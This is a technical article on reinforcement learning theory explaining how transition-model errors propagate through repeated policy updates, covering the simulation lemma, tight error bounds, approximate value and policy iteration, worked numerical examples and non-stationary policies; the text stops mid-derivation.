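# How Errors in a Learned Transition Model Propagate Through Repeated Policy Updates, and How Azuma-Hoeffding Bounds Control Them

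## What is a learned transition model, and where do its errors enter a policy update?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent makes a sequence of decisions and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Each action earns a reward and leads to a new situation. If the agent knew exactly how its surroundings respond to each action, it could compute the best behaviour in advance. Usually it has only samples of the response. One natural method is to estimate the response from those samples, which gives a learned transition model, and then plan as if the model were exact. With finitely many samples, the model is almost always slightly wrong. The usual planning methods improve a policy over dozens or hundreds of rounds, so the model's errors have many chances to make the policy worse and, less obviously, to cancel.

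### States, values and the Bellman update

The standard setting is a Markov decision process with S states and A actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1 and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The transition model is the table P of these probabilities, with one row for each of the SA state-action pairs. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the reward function is known, as is common in this theory, so only P has to be learned.

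A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s. The state value V^π(s) is the expected total discounted reward from s onwards if the agent follows π. A reward t steps away has weight γ^t in this total, where γ is the discount factor and 0 ≤ γ < 1. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the same expected total if the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. At least one policy maximises all of these values at once, and V* and Q* are its values.

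Discounting also sets a time scale, the horizon H = 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Since no reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds H.

Planning methods keep running estimates, q for the action values and v for the state values, and improve them with the Bellman update:

q_new(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′), or in short q_new = r + γPv.

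In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Value iteration repeats this update, setting v(s) to the largest q(s,a) in the state each time. With the true P, each repetition multiplies the largest error in q by at most γ. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) conclude in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the updates needed number at most H times the logarithm of the starting error divided by the target error. With γ = 0.9, reducing the error from 10 to 0.01 takes at most about 70 updates. This count grows with the horizon but does not depend on the size of the state space, so an algorithm uses its model most often in problems with long horizons.

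### Greedy and mirror-descent updates

Values are a means to a policy. After the k-th Bellman update the simplest way to get one is the greedy update, which picks in each state the action with the highest current estimate:

π_k(s) = argmax_a q_k(s,a).

A greedy policy update depends only on the order of the estimated action values. An action whose estimate is highest by 0.001 gets all the probability, even if that difference is only sampling noise.

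A mirror-descent update is more cautious. It raises the estimated value while paying a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, use the following version, in which p ranges over all probability distributions on the actions:

π_k(·|s) = argmax_p Σ_a p(a) [ q_k(s,a) − τ log( p(a)/π_{k−1}(a|s) ) − κ log p(a) ].

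The term with weight τ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it keeps the new policy near the old one. The term with weight κ rewards randomness. The method discounts older value estimates by the factor α = τ/(τ+κ). In *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, Jia and Lan (2026) present a step of this kind as a less greedy generalisation of value iteration, though they minimise costs rather than maximise rewards. A larger step size gives the divergence penalty less weight and brings the step closer to the greedy one.

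### The error of a single update

Both kinds of update need q_k, and q_k needs P. The cleanest way to estimate P is with a generative model, meaning a simulator that returns an independent sample of the next state for any state and action one asks about. With N samples from a pair (s,a), the estimate P̂(s′|s,a) is simply the fraction of them that landed in s′. Putting P̂ into the Bellman update in place of P gives

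q_k = r + γP̂v = r + γPv + ε_k, with ε_k = γ(P̂−P)v,

where v is the value estimate going into the update. The term ε_k is the per-update error. It is the only place where the sampling enters. Everything else in the line is what an agent with perfect knowledge would have computed.

The size of ε_k depends on v as much as on P̂. Suppose an action leads to one of two states, and P̂ gives the first state 0.02 too much probability and the second 0.02 too little. If v assigns those states values of 5 and 0, then with γ = 0.9 the error is 0.9 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.09. If the values are 5 and 4, the error is 0.018. If the values are equal, the error is zero however bad the estimated probabilities are, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The error therefore depends on how much v varies across the possible next states. Of the standard bounds that Chen and colleagues set out, Hoeffding's inequality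 bounds (P̂−P)v using only the largest entry of v, while Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance of v over the next state and is often much tighter.

Because of this dependence, an agent can estimate values accurately with a model that is mostly wrong. For a fixed policy, the transition table from state to state has on the order of S² free entries. Yet Chen and colleagues show that when the horizon and target accuracy are held constant, a number of samples proportional to S, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to estimate the policy's value in every state. With a thousand states, that can be a few samples for every hundred entries of the table. Such a model describes the environment poorly but is still good enough for estimating values, because the estimate uses P̂ only to average one particular v.

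In a sequence of updates, v results from earlier updates and so depends on earlier errors. This complicates the analysis because v cannot be treated as a fixed vector.

### Three things called compounding

Researchers use "error compounding" for at least three different effects, and they often cite results about one in arguments about another.

Errors can compound within a simulated trajectory, where an agent repeatedly feeds its model's predicted state back in to predict the next one. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, describe how small one-step errors grow when a model is composed with itself, and propose a model that directly predicts the outcome of a whole sequence of actions. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a simple bound for deterministic environments. If each one-step prediction is off by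 at most e, and the true dynamics stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor L per step, then after k steps the predicted state is off by at most e(1 + L + … + L^{k−1}). With L = 1 this bound is ke. With L = 1.1 it reaches 57e after 20 steps, but with L = 0.9 it never exceeds 10e. Compounding errors remain a problem for large neural simulators, and the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) lists them among the field's open challenges in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*.

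When an agent evaluates a fixed policy in an estimated model, the difference between the estimated and true values is a discounted sum of one-step errors along the horizon. The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to H, so a one-step value error of size e can become an error of at most He. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this linear growth is the best one can hope for in general, and suspects that the bad reputation of learned models comes from the one-step error itself. Many practical systems train a model to output a single next state close to the observed one, which does not ensure that the model's probabilities are close to the true ones, as the theory requires.

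The two effects can also combine when an agent values a plan by adding up rewards along an imagined trajectory, because drift in the states then causes errors in the rewards. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a return error that can grow with the square of the planning horizon. When L = 1, for example, errors of e, 2e, 3e and so on up to the horizon sum to roughly e times half the square of the horizon.

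**Errors carry over from one policy update to the next.** This happens even without imagined trajectories, and even when the policy changes. The error ε_k is part of q_k, which determines the next policy and the next v, and the next Bellman update starts from that v. An old error therefore affects later updates in three ways. It remains, discounted, in the value estimates. It changes the v that multiplies P̂−P, and so changes the size of the next error. It can also change which action the policy prefers, in which case the agent is then valuing different behaviour. Whether the errors ε_1, ε_2, … accumulate or cancel depends on the type of update and on how the samples behind them are related. What follows is mainly about this carry-over between updates, and the other two effects matter mostly because they contribute to it.

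### Where the samples come from

Textbooks usually classify reinforcement learning problems by how the learner gets its data. Chen and colleagues distinguish a generative model, online interaction and a static log of past data. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a local simulator, which can reset only to states the agent has already seen. The important question for error propagation, though, is whether the samples used to estimate P̂ are independent of the v that P̂ multiplies.

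With fresh samples at every update, they are. The algorithm of Kozuno and colleagues asks the generative model for M new next states from every state-action pair in each of its K updates, which makes KMSA samples in total. When the new samples arrive, v is already settled, so the expected value of ε_k given everything observed earlier is zero. A random term with that property is a martingale difference, and it is the raw material of the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality. (Kozuno and colleagues class their method as model-free, since it never stores a full table P̂. The per-update error has the same form anyway.)

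The second arrangement is to sample once and reuse the data. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, study an algorithm that draws a fixed number of samples from each pair, builds one P̂, and uses it for every update. The planning scheme in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) also uses a single empirical model. When the learner returns the policy that is optimal in the estimated model, the method is called the plug-in estimator. Reuse requires only NSA samples in total, N per pair, but from the second update on, v is no longer independent of P̂, because it was computed with it. The deviation P̂−P is also the same in every update, so there is no new independent sampling error to offset the earlier error. However, for the same total budget, each of K fresh estimates is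 about √K times noisier than the single reused one, so fresh sampling can only compete if the errors of different updates partly cancel.

In the third arrangement, the agent gathers its own data by acting. It can't sample a state-action pair it never reaches, and how often it reaches a pair depends on its policies, which depend on its earlier errors. An action that looked poor through bad luck may go untried, leaving its estimate uncorrected. The natural measure of success is often regret, the total reward lost compared with playing an optimal policy from the start.

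None of this covers a simulator that is itself wrong, which Jia and Lan count as a form of model misspecification. More samples from such a simulator only give a more precise estimate of the wrong P.

### A two-loop example

A very small problem can show most of these effects. It is a simplified version of a construction that Azar and colleagues use to prove that every algorithm needs at least a certain number of samples.

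The start state has reward 0 and two actions. Action 1 always leads to loop 1, and action 2 always leads to loop 2. Each loop is a state that gives a reward of 1 per step and has only one action. After each step, loop 1 continues with probability 0.90 and loop 2 with probability 0.88. Otherwise the process ends with no further reward. The discount factor is 0.9, so H = 10.

A loop with continuation probability p has value V = 1 + γpV, so V = 1/(1−γp). This is 1/0.19 = 5.26 for loop 1 and 1/0.208 = 4.81 for loop 2. The start state is one step earlier, so the two actions are worth 0.9 times as much there, or 4.74 and 4.33. Action 1 is better by 0.41.

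Value iteration with the true probabilities, starting from estimates of zero, goes as follows.

| After update | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Start, action 1 | Start, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 1.79 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 2.47 | 2.42 | 1.63 | 1.61 |
| Limit | 5.26 | 4.81 | 4.74 | 4.33 |

The two actions are tied at the start state until the third update, when action 1 moves ahead by less than 0.02. A greedy update then puts all its weight on action 1. Starting from an even split, a mirror-descent update with τ = 1 and κ = 0 would put only about 60% of its weight on action 1, even if it used the final values, 4.74 and 4.33.

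Sampling errors arise only in the loops. The moves out of the start state are certain, so any sample of them is exact and the per-update error there is always zero. In a loop the error is ε_k = γ(p̂−p)v, where p̂ is the estimated continuation probability and v is the current estimate of the loop's value. This error is zero in the first update, because v is zero, and then grows with v. It reaches the start state one update later, as part of the loop's estimated value. A hundred samples from loop 1 leave p̂ with a standard deviation of 0.03, which is more than the 0.02 difference between the two loops, so an agent with that much data could easily rank the actions in the wrong order.

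## How far can a wrong model misjudge a single fixed policy?

During repeated updates, the policy and the value estimates change together, so the effect of any one error is hard to isolate. A fixed policy π is simpler to analyze. The simulation lemma gives an exact formula for the difference between the value of π in the agent's estimated model and its true value.

### The simulation lemma

Once π is fixed, the transition model reduces to a table of probabilities from each state to each next state. Let P and P̂ be the true and estimated versions of this smaller table, r the expected reward in each state under π, and V and V̂ the values of π under P and P̂. Each value satisfies its own Bellman equation:

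V = r + γPV and V̂ = r + γP̂V̂.

Subtracting one from the other removes the reward. Adding and subtracting γP̂V then gives

V − V̂ = γ(P−P̂)V + γP̂(V−V̂).

The unknown difference V − V̂ is now on both sides. Collecting it on the left and inverting the matrix in front of it gives the lemma, where I is the identity matrix:

V − V̂ = γ(I−γP̂)⁻¹(P−P̂)V.

Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, proves the same identity for action values.

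The factor (P−P̂)V is the one-step error, which is how far off the average value of the next state is when computed with the estimated probabilities. It looks like the per-update error ε_k, except that P−P̂ multiplies the true value of a fixed policy instead of a running estimate. The γ discounts this error because the next state is one step away.

The inverse equals the sum I + γP̂ + γ²P̂² + …. Its entry for states s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows π in the estimated model. Each row sums to H. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* divides such a row by H to get a probability distribution over the states that a policy visits.

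So the total error is the sum over states of the one-step error times the discounted visits to that state. The formula is exact, and the one-step errors keep their signs, so an overestimate in one state can offset an underestimate in another. Exchanging the two models in the derivation gives V − V̂ = γ(I−γP)⁻¹(P−P̂)V̂. This version counts visits in the real environment, so a wrong row of P̂ adds no error to the estimated value if π never reaches the corresponding state there.

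### From the identity to a bound

Suppose that in every state the true and estimated probabilities differ by at most ε_P in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. Every entry of V lies between 0 and H. Subtracting H/2 from all of them changes nothing, because each row of P−P̂ sums to zero, and the shifted values lie between −H/2 and H/2. No one-step error can then exceed ε_P H/2. Since the discounted visits sum to H,

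|V − V̂| ≤ γH²ε_P/2 in every state.

One factor of H counts the steps at which the error can recur. The other arises because a single misdirected step can change the value by up to H. Jiang's linear growth has only one factor of H because it starts from a one-step error already measured in units of value.

Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to determine how often an agent must visit a state before it can rely on its estimates there. They assume each transition probability is off by at most α, and they ignore every path that crosses a transition with probability below √α because such paths are rare enough not to matter. On the remaining paths, the relative error is at most √α per step, and it compounds over the horizon.

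For a value error of e, Kearns and Singh's path argument requires α to be of order (e/(SH²))², up to constants and logarithms. The matrix identity requires only α of order e/(SH²), the square root of their requirement, because an entry-by-entry error of α makes ε_P at most Sα. With 100 states, H = 10 and e = 1, the matrix identity requires an accuracy of roughly one in ten thousand, while the path argument requires one in a hundred million.

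Even the improved bound is usually much larger than the actual error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the two on a small engine-replacement problem, where the choice is to keep or replace an engine at low or high mileage. With 25 samples per state-action pair, the error in the optimal value averaged 0.50 over 200 runs, and the bound averaged 14.0. With 5,000 samples per pair, the averages were 0.036 and 1.02. The average bound was about 28 times the average error at both sample sizes, and both shrank at nearly the expected rate of one over the square root of the sample size.

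The bound is loose partly because it uses ε_P. Jamieson shows that learning every row to a given L1 accuracy takes a number of samples per state-action pair proportional to S, so the total is proportional to S²A. This gives a guarantee for all policies at once, which is more than planning requires.

### Why planning seeks out errors in its own favour

In the two-loop problem, suppose the estimated continuation probability is exact for loop 1 but is 0.91 for loop 2, where the true value is 0.88. With 100 samples, an estimate at least this high for loop 2 occurs about one time in five.

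The estimated value of loop 2 is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.91) = 5.52 and the true value is 4.81, so the model overstates it by 0.72. The lemma gives the same result. The one-step error is 0.03 × 4.81 = 0.144 and the discounted number of visits to the loop in the estimated model is 5.52, so the overstatement is 0.9 × 5.52 × 0.144 = 0.72. The L1 error is 0.06, because the probability of ending is also off by 0.03, so the general bound is 2.7.

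At the start state, the planner now compares 4.74 for action 1 with 4.97 for action 2, so it picks action 2. The true value of action 2 is 4.33, so the true loss is 4.74 − 4.33 = 0.41, and the planner's estimate for action 2 is 0.65 too high.

If the error had gone the other way and the estimate for loop 2 had been 0.85, the planner would have chosen action 1 and lost nothing. Errors of the same size but opposite sign have different consequences because the planner picks the option with the highest estimate. It therefore keeps an option whose estimate is too high and discards one whose estimate is too low.

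The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose there are ten loops, each with a true continuation probability of 0.88 and 100 samples. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten will typically be about 0.93, which corresponds to a value of about 6.1. The planner picks that loop and overstates its value by about 1.3, though it loses no reward because the loops are identical. A planner that chooses among thousands of policies has many more chances to find an overestimate.

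For the same reason, a policy's value in the model that produced it is poor evidence of how good the policy is. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, makes this point about audits: training has already optimised the policy against the errors the audit should detect.

### What the planned policy can lose

The simulation lemma compares one policy in two models. The loss from planning compares two policies in the real environment: π*, which is truly optimal, and π̂, which is optimal in the estimated model. A split into three terms connects the two problems:

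V^{π*} − V^{π̂} = (V^{π*} − V̂^{π*}) + (V̂^{π*} − V̂^{π̂}) + (V̂^{π̂} − V^{π̂}).

The middle bracket is never positive, since no policy beats π̂ in the estimated model. Each outer bracket is the model's error on one fixed policy, so by the lemma it is at most γH²ε_P/2. The loss is therefore at most γH²ε_P. This holds even though π̂ depends on the samples, because the bound on ε_P covers every policy at once. Sharper analyses of the plug-in estimator don't use a bound that covers every policy, so they have to handle the dependence directly.

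In the example the three brackets are 0, −0.24 and 0.65, which sum to 0.41.

The factor of two arises because the model can underestimate the value of π* and overestimate the value of π̂. Suppose the estimates were 0.889 for loop 1 and 0.891 for loop 2. The errors at the start state would be only 0.23 and 0.22, but the planner would still choose action 2 and lose 0.41. An error of 0.011 in each loop causes the same loss as an error of 0.03 in one of them. The loss comes close to the full amount only when the two errors are large and opposite in sign and the estimated values are nearly tied.

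The same reasoning shows when an agent with imperfect estimates will still make the best choice. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies it to an agent that picks from a list of candidates using estimates with error at most e. The agent's pick is worth at most 2e less than the best candidate, and the agent is certain to pick the best if its value exceeds the next by more than 2e. In the two-loop problem this gap is 0.41, so estimates within 0.20 of the true values at the start state guarantee the best choice. Something similar probably explains why the planned policy in the engine-replacement experiment was optimal in all 200 runs at every sample size, including those with a value error of 0.50.

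### A bound that stays below the largest possible value

No value exceeds H, so the classical bound, γH²ε_P/2, is vacuous when it exceeds H. This happens once ε_P exceeds 2/(γH), which is 0.22 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.02 at γ = 0.99. With the longer horizon, the bound gives no guarantee for a model that puts just over 1% of the probability in the wrong place.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the defect to how the classical proof bounds drift. After t steps, the agent has one distribution over states in the real environment and another in the model. The L1 distance between them grows by at most ε_P per step, so the model misplaces at most tε_P/2 of the probability. Summing these bounds over t with weights γ^t gives exactly γH²ε_P/2. But tε_P/2 grows without limit, while the misplaced probability cannot exceed one.

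Lobel and Parr count the overlap instead, the probability that the two distributions have in common. Rows at L1 distance ε_P overlap by at least 1 − ε_P/2. Each step preserves at least this fraction of the overlap so far, so at least (1 − ε_P/2)^t is left after t steps. Only the rest can earn a different reward, and the difference is at most 1 per step. Summing over all steps gives

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε_P/2)).

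If the rewards are also uncertain by up to ε_R, the numerator of the second fraction becomes 1 − ε_R.

With x = γHε_P/2, the classical bound is Hx and the new one is Hx/(1+x), which is always less than H.

| L1 error ε_P | γ = 0.9, classical | γ = 0.9, Lobel and Parr | γ = 0.99, classical | γ = 0.99, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 99 | 50 |
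| 0.06 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 297 | 75 |
| 0.2 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 990 | 91 |
| Largest possible value | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Lobel and Parr construct a case that attains this bound, so no better bound is possible from ε_P alone. Their case is a loop of the kind above, which continues forever in the true environment and so has value H. In the model, the loop ends with probability ε_P/2 at each step, which works like extra discounting and lowers the value to 1/(1−γ(1−ε_P/2)).

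The new bound is a large improvement only where the classical bound was useless. When x is small, the two nearly agree, so keeping the same value accuracy over a longer horizon still requires reducing ε_P in proportion to 1/H². The new bound is also tight only for the worst environment. For the misjudged loop, it gives 2.1 while the actual error is 0.72, partly because the real loop ends 12% of the time and its value is never close to 10.

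Lobel and Parr extend the argument to episodes of fixed length without discounting. For 100 steps and ε_P = 0.02, the classical method gives an error bound of 49.5 and theirs gives 36.6.

### When the horizon or the L1 distance is missing

A stochastic shortest path problem has neither a discount factor nor a fixed length. The agent incurs a cost at every step until it reaches a goal, and a bad policy may never get there. Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model*, point out that model errors can then accumulate indefinitely. Their version of the lemma applies only if ε_P times the policy's largest expected cost in the model is at most twice the smallest cost of a step. Under that condition, a policy that is sure to reach the goal in the model also reaches it in reality, and the error in its expected cost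 is at most 7ε_P times the square of the largest expected cost, divided by the smallest step cost. The ratio of largest expected cost to smallest step cost takes the place of H, and the agent does not know it in advance.

Continuous states cause a different difficulty. If a deterministic model places a robot's leg a millimetre from where it really lands, the predicted and true next-state distributions do not overlap, so their L1 distance is 2, the maximum. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) therefore measures the distance between the predicted and true states themselves. It bounds the value error by a multiple of the reward error plus a multiple of the state error, provided that γL(1+ℓ) < 1, where L limits how much the dynamics can stretch distances between inputs and ℓ does the same for the policy. This condition is restrictive because, with L = 1 and γ = 0.99, ℓ must be below about 0.01,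 so the policy can hardly react to the state.

### Training a simulator for the policies that will run in it

Improving a model's average accuracy does not necessarily stop policies from exploiting its errors. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained policies inside a neural simulator of a four-legged robot and ran them in a separate physics simulation. All 18 fine-tuned copies of the network that Singh tested predicted that physics better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of them produced policies that failed, while the original produced policies that walked. Singh also found that the fall predictor had been trained only on true states, never on the simulator's own predictions. A policy could therefore reach imagined states where the predictor was unreliable and "fall" there without penalty. The audit covers one robot with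 one gait, and Singh built the physics model by hand, so the results may not generalize.

The position paper *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that a model's fidelity has meaning only relative to a stated set of policies, value functions and outcomes. The simulation lemma supports this view, since its visits and values both depend on the policy.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, turn the idea into a training objective. They look for the model P̂ that minimises the largest value error over all policies of interest:

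min over P̂ of max over π of |V^π − V̂^π|.

They treat this as a game between a model and an adversary that searches for the policy with the largest error. Suppose a background television shows static. Ordinary training penalizes a model that ignores the static, because it predicts the scene badly. In the game, the same model has no value error if the static affects neither the rewards nor any state that matters.

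Dann and colleagues' main theoretical step is to turn the search over all policies, which sounds intractable, into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They keep the real environment's transitions and replace the reward for each state-action pair with the model's one-step error. If the values vary smoothly with the state, every policy's value error is at most a multiple of the highest total achievable in this "Error-MDP". This is the exchanged form of the simulation lemma, in which local errors are multiplied by visits in the real environment. Dann and colleagues call the relation a duality, but the theorem gives only an upper bound. Their one-step error is a distance and has no sign, so a policy can score highly in the Error-MDP even though its errors cancel in the value.

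The search also guides data collection, which matters because data from the policy in use may never reveal some errors. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that sells out. The retailer learns that customers bought everything in stock, but not whether a larger order would have sold too. Refitting the simulator to such data can leave its error about larger orders uncorrected. Dann and colleagues instead send the agent to wherever a second network, the critic, can best distinguish real next states from simulated ones, and then retrain the model on the data collected there.

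In five control tasks whose initial data under-represented difficult regions such as ground contacts and joint limits, this method reduced prediction error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with standard training. On the pendulum task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081. The standard model saw only the biased initial data, so some of the gain must come from the extra samples rather than the objective.

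In a fairer comparison, both methods had a million steps in the real environment, and the baseline collected its data by pursuing reward. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies purely inside each simulator. Policies trained in the adversarial simulator came close to optimal real performance in all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline's simulator failed in three. *Sim2Act* (2026) also requires the policy's performance to stay stable under small perturbations of the simulator's predictions.

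## Why can repeated greedy updates enlarge an error by the square of the horizon?

For a fixed policy, a one-step value error of size e becomes an error of at most He. If the policy instead changes after every update, and each update has an error of at most ε, the final policy can lose up to 2γH²ε, or 19,800ε when γ = 0.99. One factor of H comes from the same accumulation as in the fixed-policy case, and the other comes from following a single greedy policy forever. A planner can avoid most of this second factor by returning several of its past policies instead of only the last.

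### Approximate value iteration and policy iteration

Write Tv for the result of an exact Bellman update followed by taking the largest action value in each state. Approximate value iteration repeats this step with an error:

v_k = Tv_{k−1} + ε_k, with |ε_k| ≤ ε in every state.

The policy π_k is greedy for v_{k−1}, so in each state it picks the action with the largest r + γPv_{k−1}. The analysis uses only the size of the error, which may come from sampling, as with γ(P̂−P)v, or from a function approximator that cannot represent Tv exactly.

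Approximate policy iteration does more work in each update. It estimates the long-run value of the current policy and then takes the greedy policy for that estimate:

v_k = V^{π_k} + ε_k, with π_{k+1} greedy for v_k.

For both algorithms, the loss V* − V^{π_k} is at most 2γε/(1−γ)² in every state in the limit of many updates. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) lists more than twenty earlier works in which this constant appears. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (Lesner and Scherrer, 2018) covers the algorithms in between, which apply the current policy's Bellman update a limited number of times before improving the policy again. The bound is the same for any number of these Bellman updates.

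### Where the two factors come from

Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, gives a short proof for value iteration in two stages.

In the first stage, errors add up in the value estimate. An exact update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and the new error adds at most ε. An estimate that was off by e is therefore off by at most γe + ε afterwards. Repeating this many times gives a limit of

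ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1−γ) = Hε,

whatever the starting estimate.

The second stage is acting on the estimate. Suppose v is off by at most e in every state and π is greedy for v. After one step of discounting, the action values are off by at most γe. A single greedy choice, followed by optimal behaviour, therefore loses at most 2γe, for the same reason that the planning loss had a factor of two. But π does not behave optimally afterwards. It is greedy for the same wrong v at every later step, and if D is its largest loss from any state, then

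D ≤ 2γe + γD, so D ≤ 2γe/(1−γ) = 2γHe.

Putting in e = Hε gives 2γH²ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the value estimate is off by at most 0.1 and the policy loses at most 1.8.

In policy iteration, the first factor of H arises because the policy repeats its mistake. The estimate of V^{π_k} is off by at most ε, so one greedy choice followed by π_k is at most 2γε worse than following π_k throughout. The new policy makes such a choice at every step, so it can be worse than the old one by up to 2γHε. Scherrer and Lesner's proof then shows that each update multiplies the existing loss by γ and adds at most 2γHε, so the bound on the loss after many updates is again 2γH²ε.

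A planner with sampled data usually ranks actions by its noisy estimates q_k, because it cannot compute r + γPv_{k−1} exactly. Munos shows that the constant stays the same if one measures both the errors and the loss in action values.

### A chain that attains the bound

The constant cannot be improved without further assumptions. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis showed this for policy iteration with a small deterministic problem, and Scherrer and Lesner later used the same problem to show it for value iteration.

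The states 1, 2, 3, … form a chain. State 1 loops to itself with reward 0. In every later state i, the agent can move to state i−1 with reward 0, or stay where it is with reward

r_i = −2ε(γ + γ² + … + γ^{i−1}).

The best policy always moves, so V* is 0 everywhere. Value iteration starts from these correct values. In update k, the error is −ε in state k, +ε in state k+1 and zero elsewhere. The first two updates with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 are as follows.

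| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying | 0 | −0.018 | −0.0342 | −0.0488 |
| Starting estimate v_0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error in update 1 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate v_1 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Update 2, value of moving | none | −0.009 | +0.009 | 0 |
| Update 2, value of staying | −0.009 | −0.009 | −0.0342 | −0.0488 |
| Error in update 2 | 0 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0 |
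| Estimate v_2 | −0.009 | −0.019 | +0.019 | 0 |

After the first update, v_1 consists only of the errors, which are −0.01 in state 1 and 0.01 in state 2. In state 2, moving leads to state 1, so its estimated value is 0.9 × (−0.01) = −0.009. Staying gives a reward of −0.018 and leads back to state 2, so its estimated value is −0.018 + 0.9 × 0.01 = −0.009. The two actions are tied, so a greedy policy may choose to stay. An agent following that policy stays forever, so the policy's true value in state 2 is −0.018/(1−0.9) = −0.18.

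The second update's errors add to what is left of the first update's errors, so state 2 is now undervalued by 0.019 and state 3 is overvalued by the same amount. In state 3, moving looks worth 0.9 × (−0.019) = −0.0171 and staying looks worth −0.0342 + 0.0171 = −0.0171, so the two tie again. Staying in state 3 forever has a value of −0.342. In state 2, moving is clearly better again. Each new policy corrects the previous policy's mistake and makes a larger one in the next state.

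Further along the chain, the two opposite errors approach −0.1 and +0.1, as the first stage of the proof allows. Together they can hide a penalty of up to 0.18 for staying, and incurring that penalty at every step adds up to a loss of 1.8. The loss is 1.17 when the mistake reaches state 11 and 1.62 when it reaches state 23.

If the errors may be even slightly larger than 0.01, they can make staying look strictly better every time, so the example doesn't depend on ties being broken unfavorably.

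The chain can also be finite. Scherrer (2018), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, uses k+1 states for k updates, with a real decision in only one of them. Every error is negative and occurs at the state that the discounted sum of the earlier errors has just reached, so the sum grows in magnitude as it moves towards the decision. Scherrer measures an error by its span, the difference between its largest and smallest entries, because adding the same amount to every state's value never changes a greedy choice. An error with entries between −ε and +ε has a span of at most 2ε, which explains the 2 in the usual constant.

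With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if ε is small enough. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 the bound is 198, but no policy can lose more than H = 100. The chain reaches 198 only because its staying rewards fall to almost −1.98. Those rewards fit into a range of width 1 only if ε is at most 1/(2γH), or about 0.005 here, which is also the error at which the bound equals H.

### Cycling through past policies

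Scherrer and Lesner keep value iteration's updates but change the policy it returns. Their non-stationary policy cycles through the last m greedy policies, newest first. π_k chooses the first action, π_{k−1} the second, and so on back to π_{k−m+1}, and then the cycle repeats.

The order matches how the planner computed v_k. It supposed that the agent follows π_k for one step and then receives v_{k−1}, which it had computed by supposing one step of π_{k−1}, and so on. So v_k is close to the value of following π_k, π_{k−1}, π_{k−2} and so on in turn, but it can be far from the value of following π_k forever. In the chain, v_2 puts state 2 at −0.019, but staying there forever is worth −0.18.

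The proof makes this precise. Let T_j be the Bellman update for the fixed policy π_j. Since π_k is greedy for v_{k−1}, Tv_{k−1} = T_k v_{k−1}. Replacing v_{k−1} by T_{k−1}v_{k−2} + ε_{k−1}, and continuing back through the cycle, gives

Tv_{k−1} = T_k T_{k−1} … T_{k−m+1} v_{k−m} + discounted errors,

where the discounted errors total at most (γ + γ² + … + γ^{m−1})ε. Let W be the true value of the cycling policy. After m steps the cycle begins again, so

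W = T_k T_{k−1} … T_{k−m+1} W.

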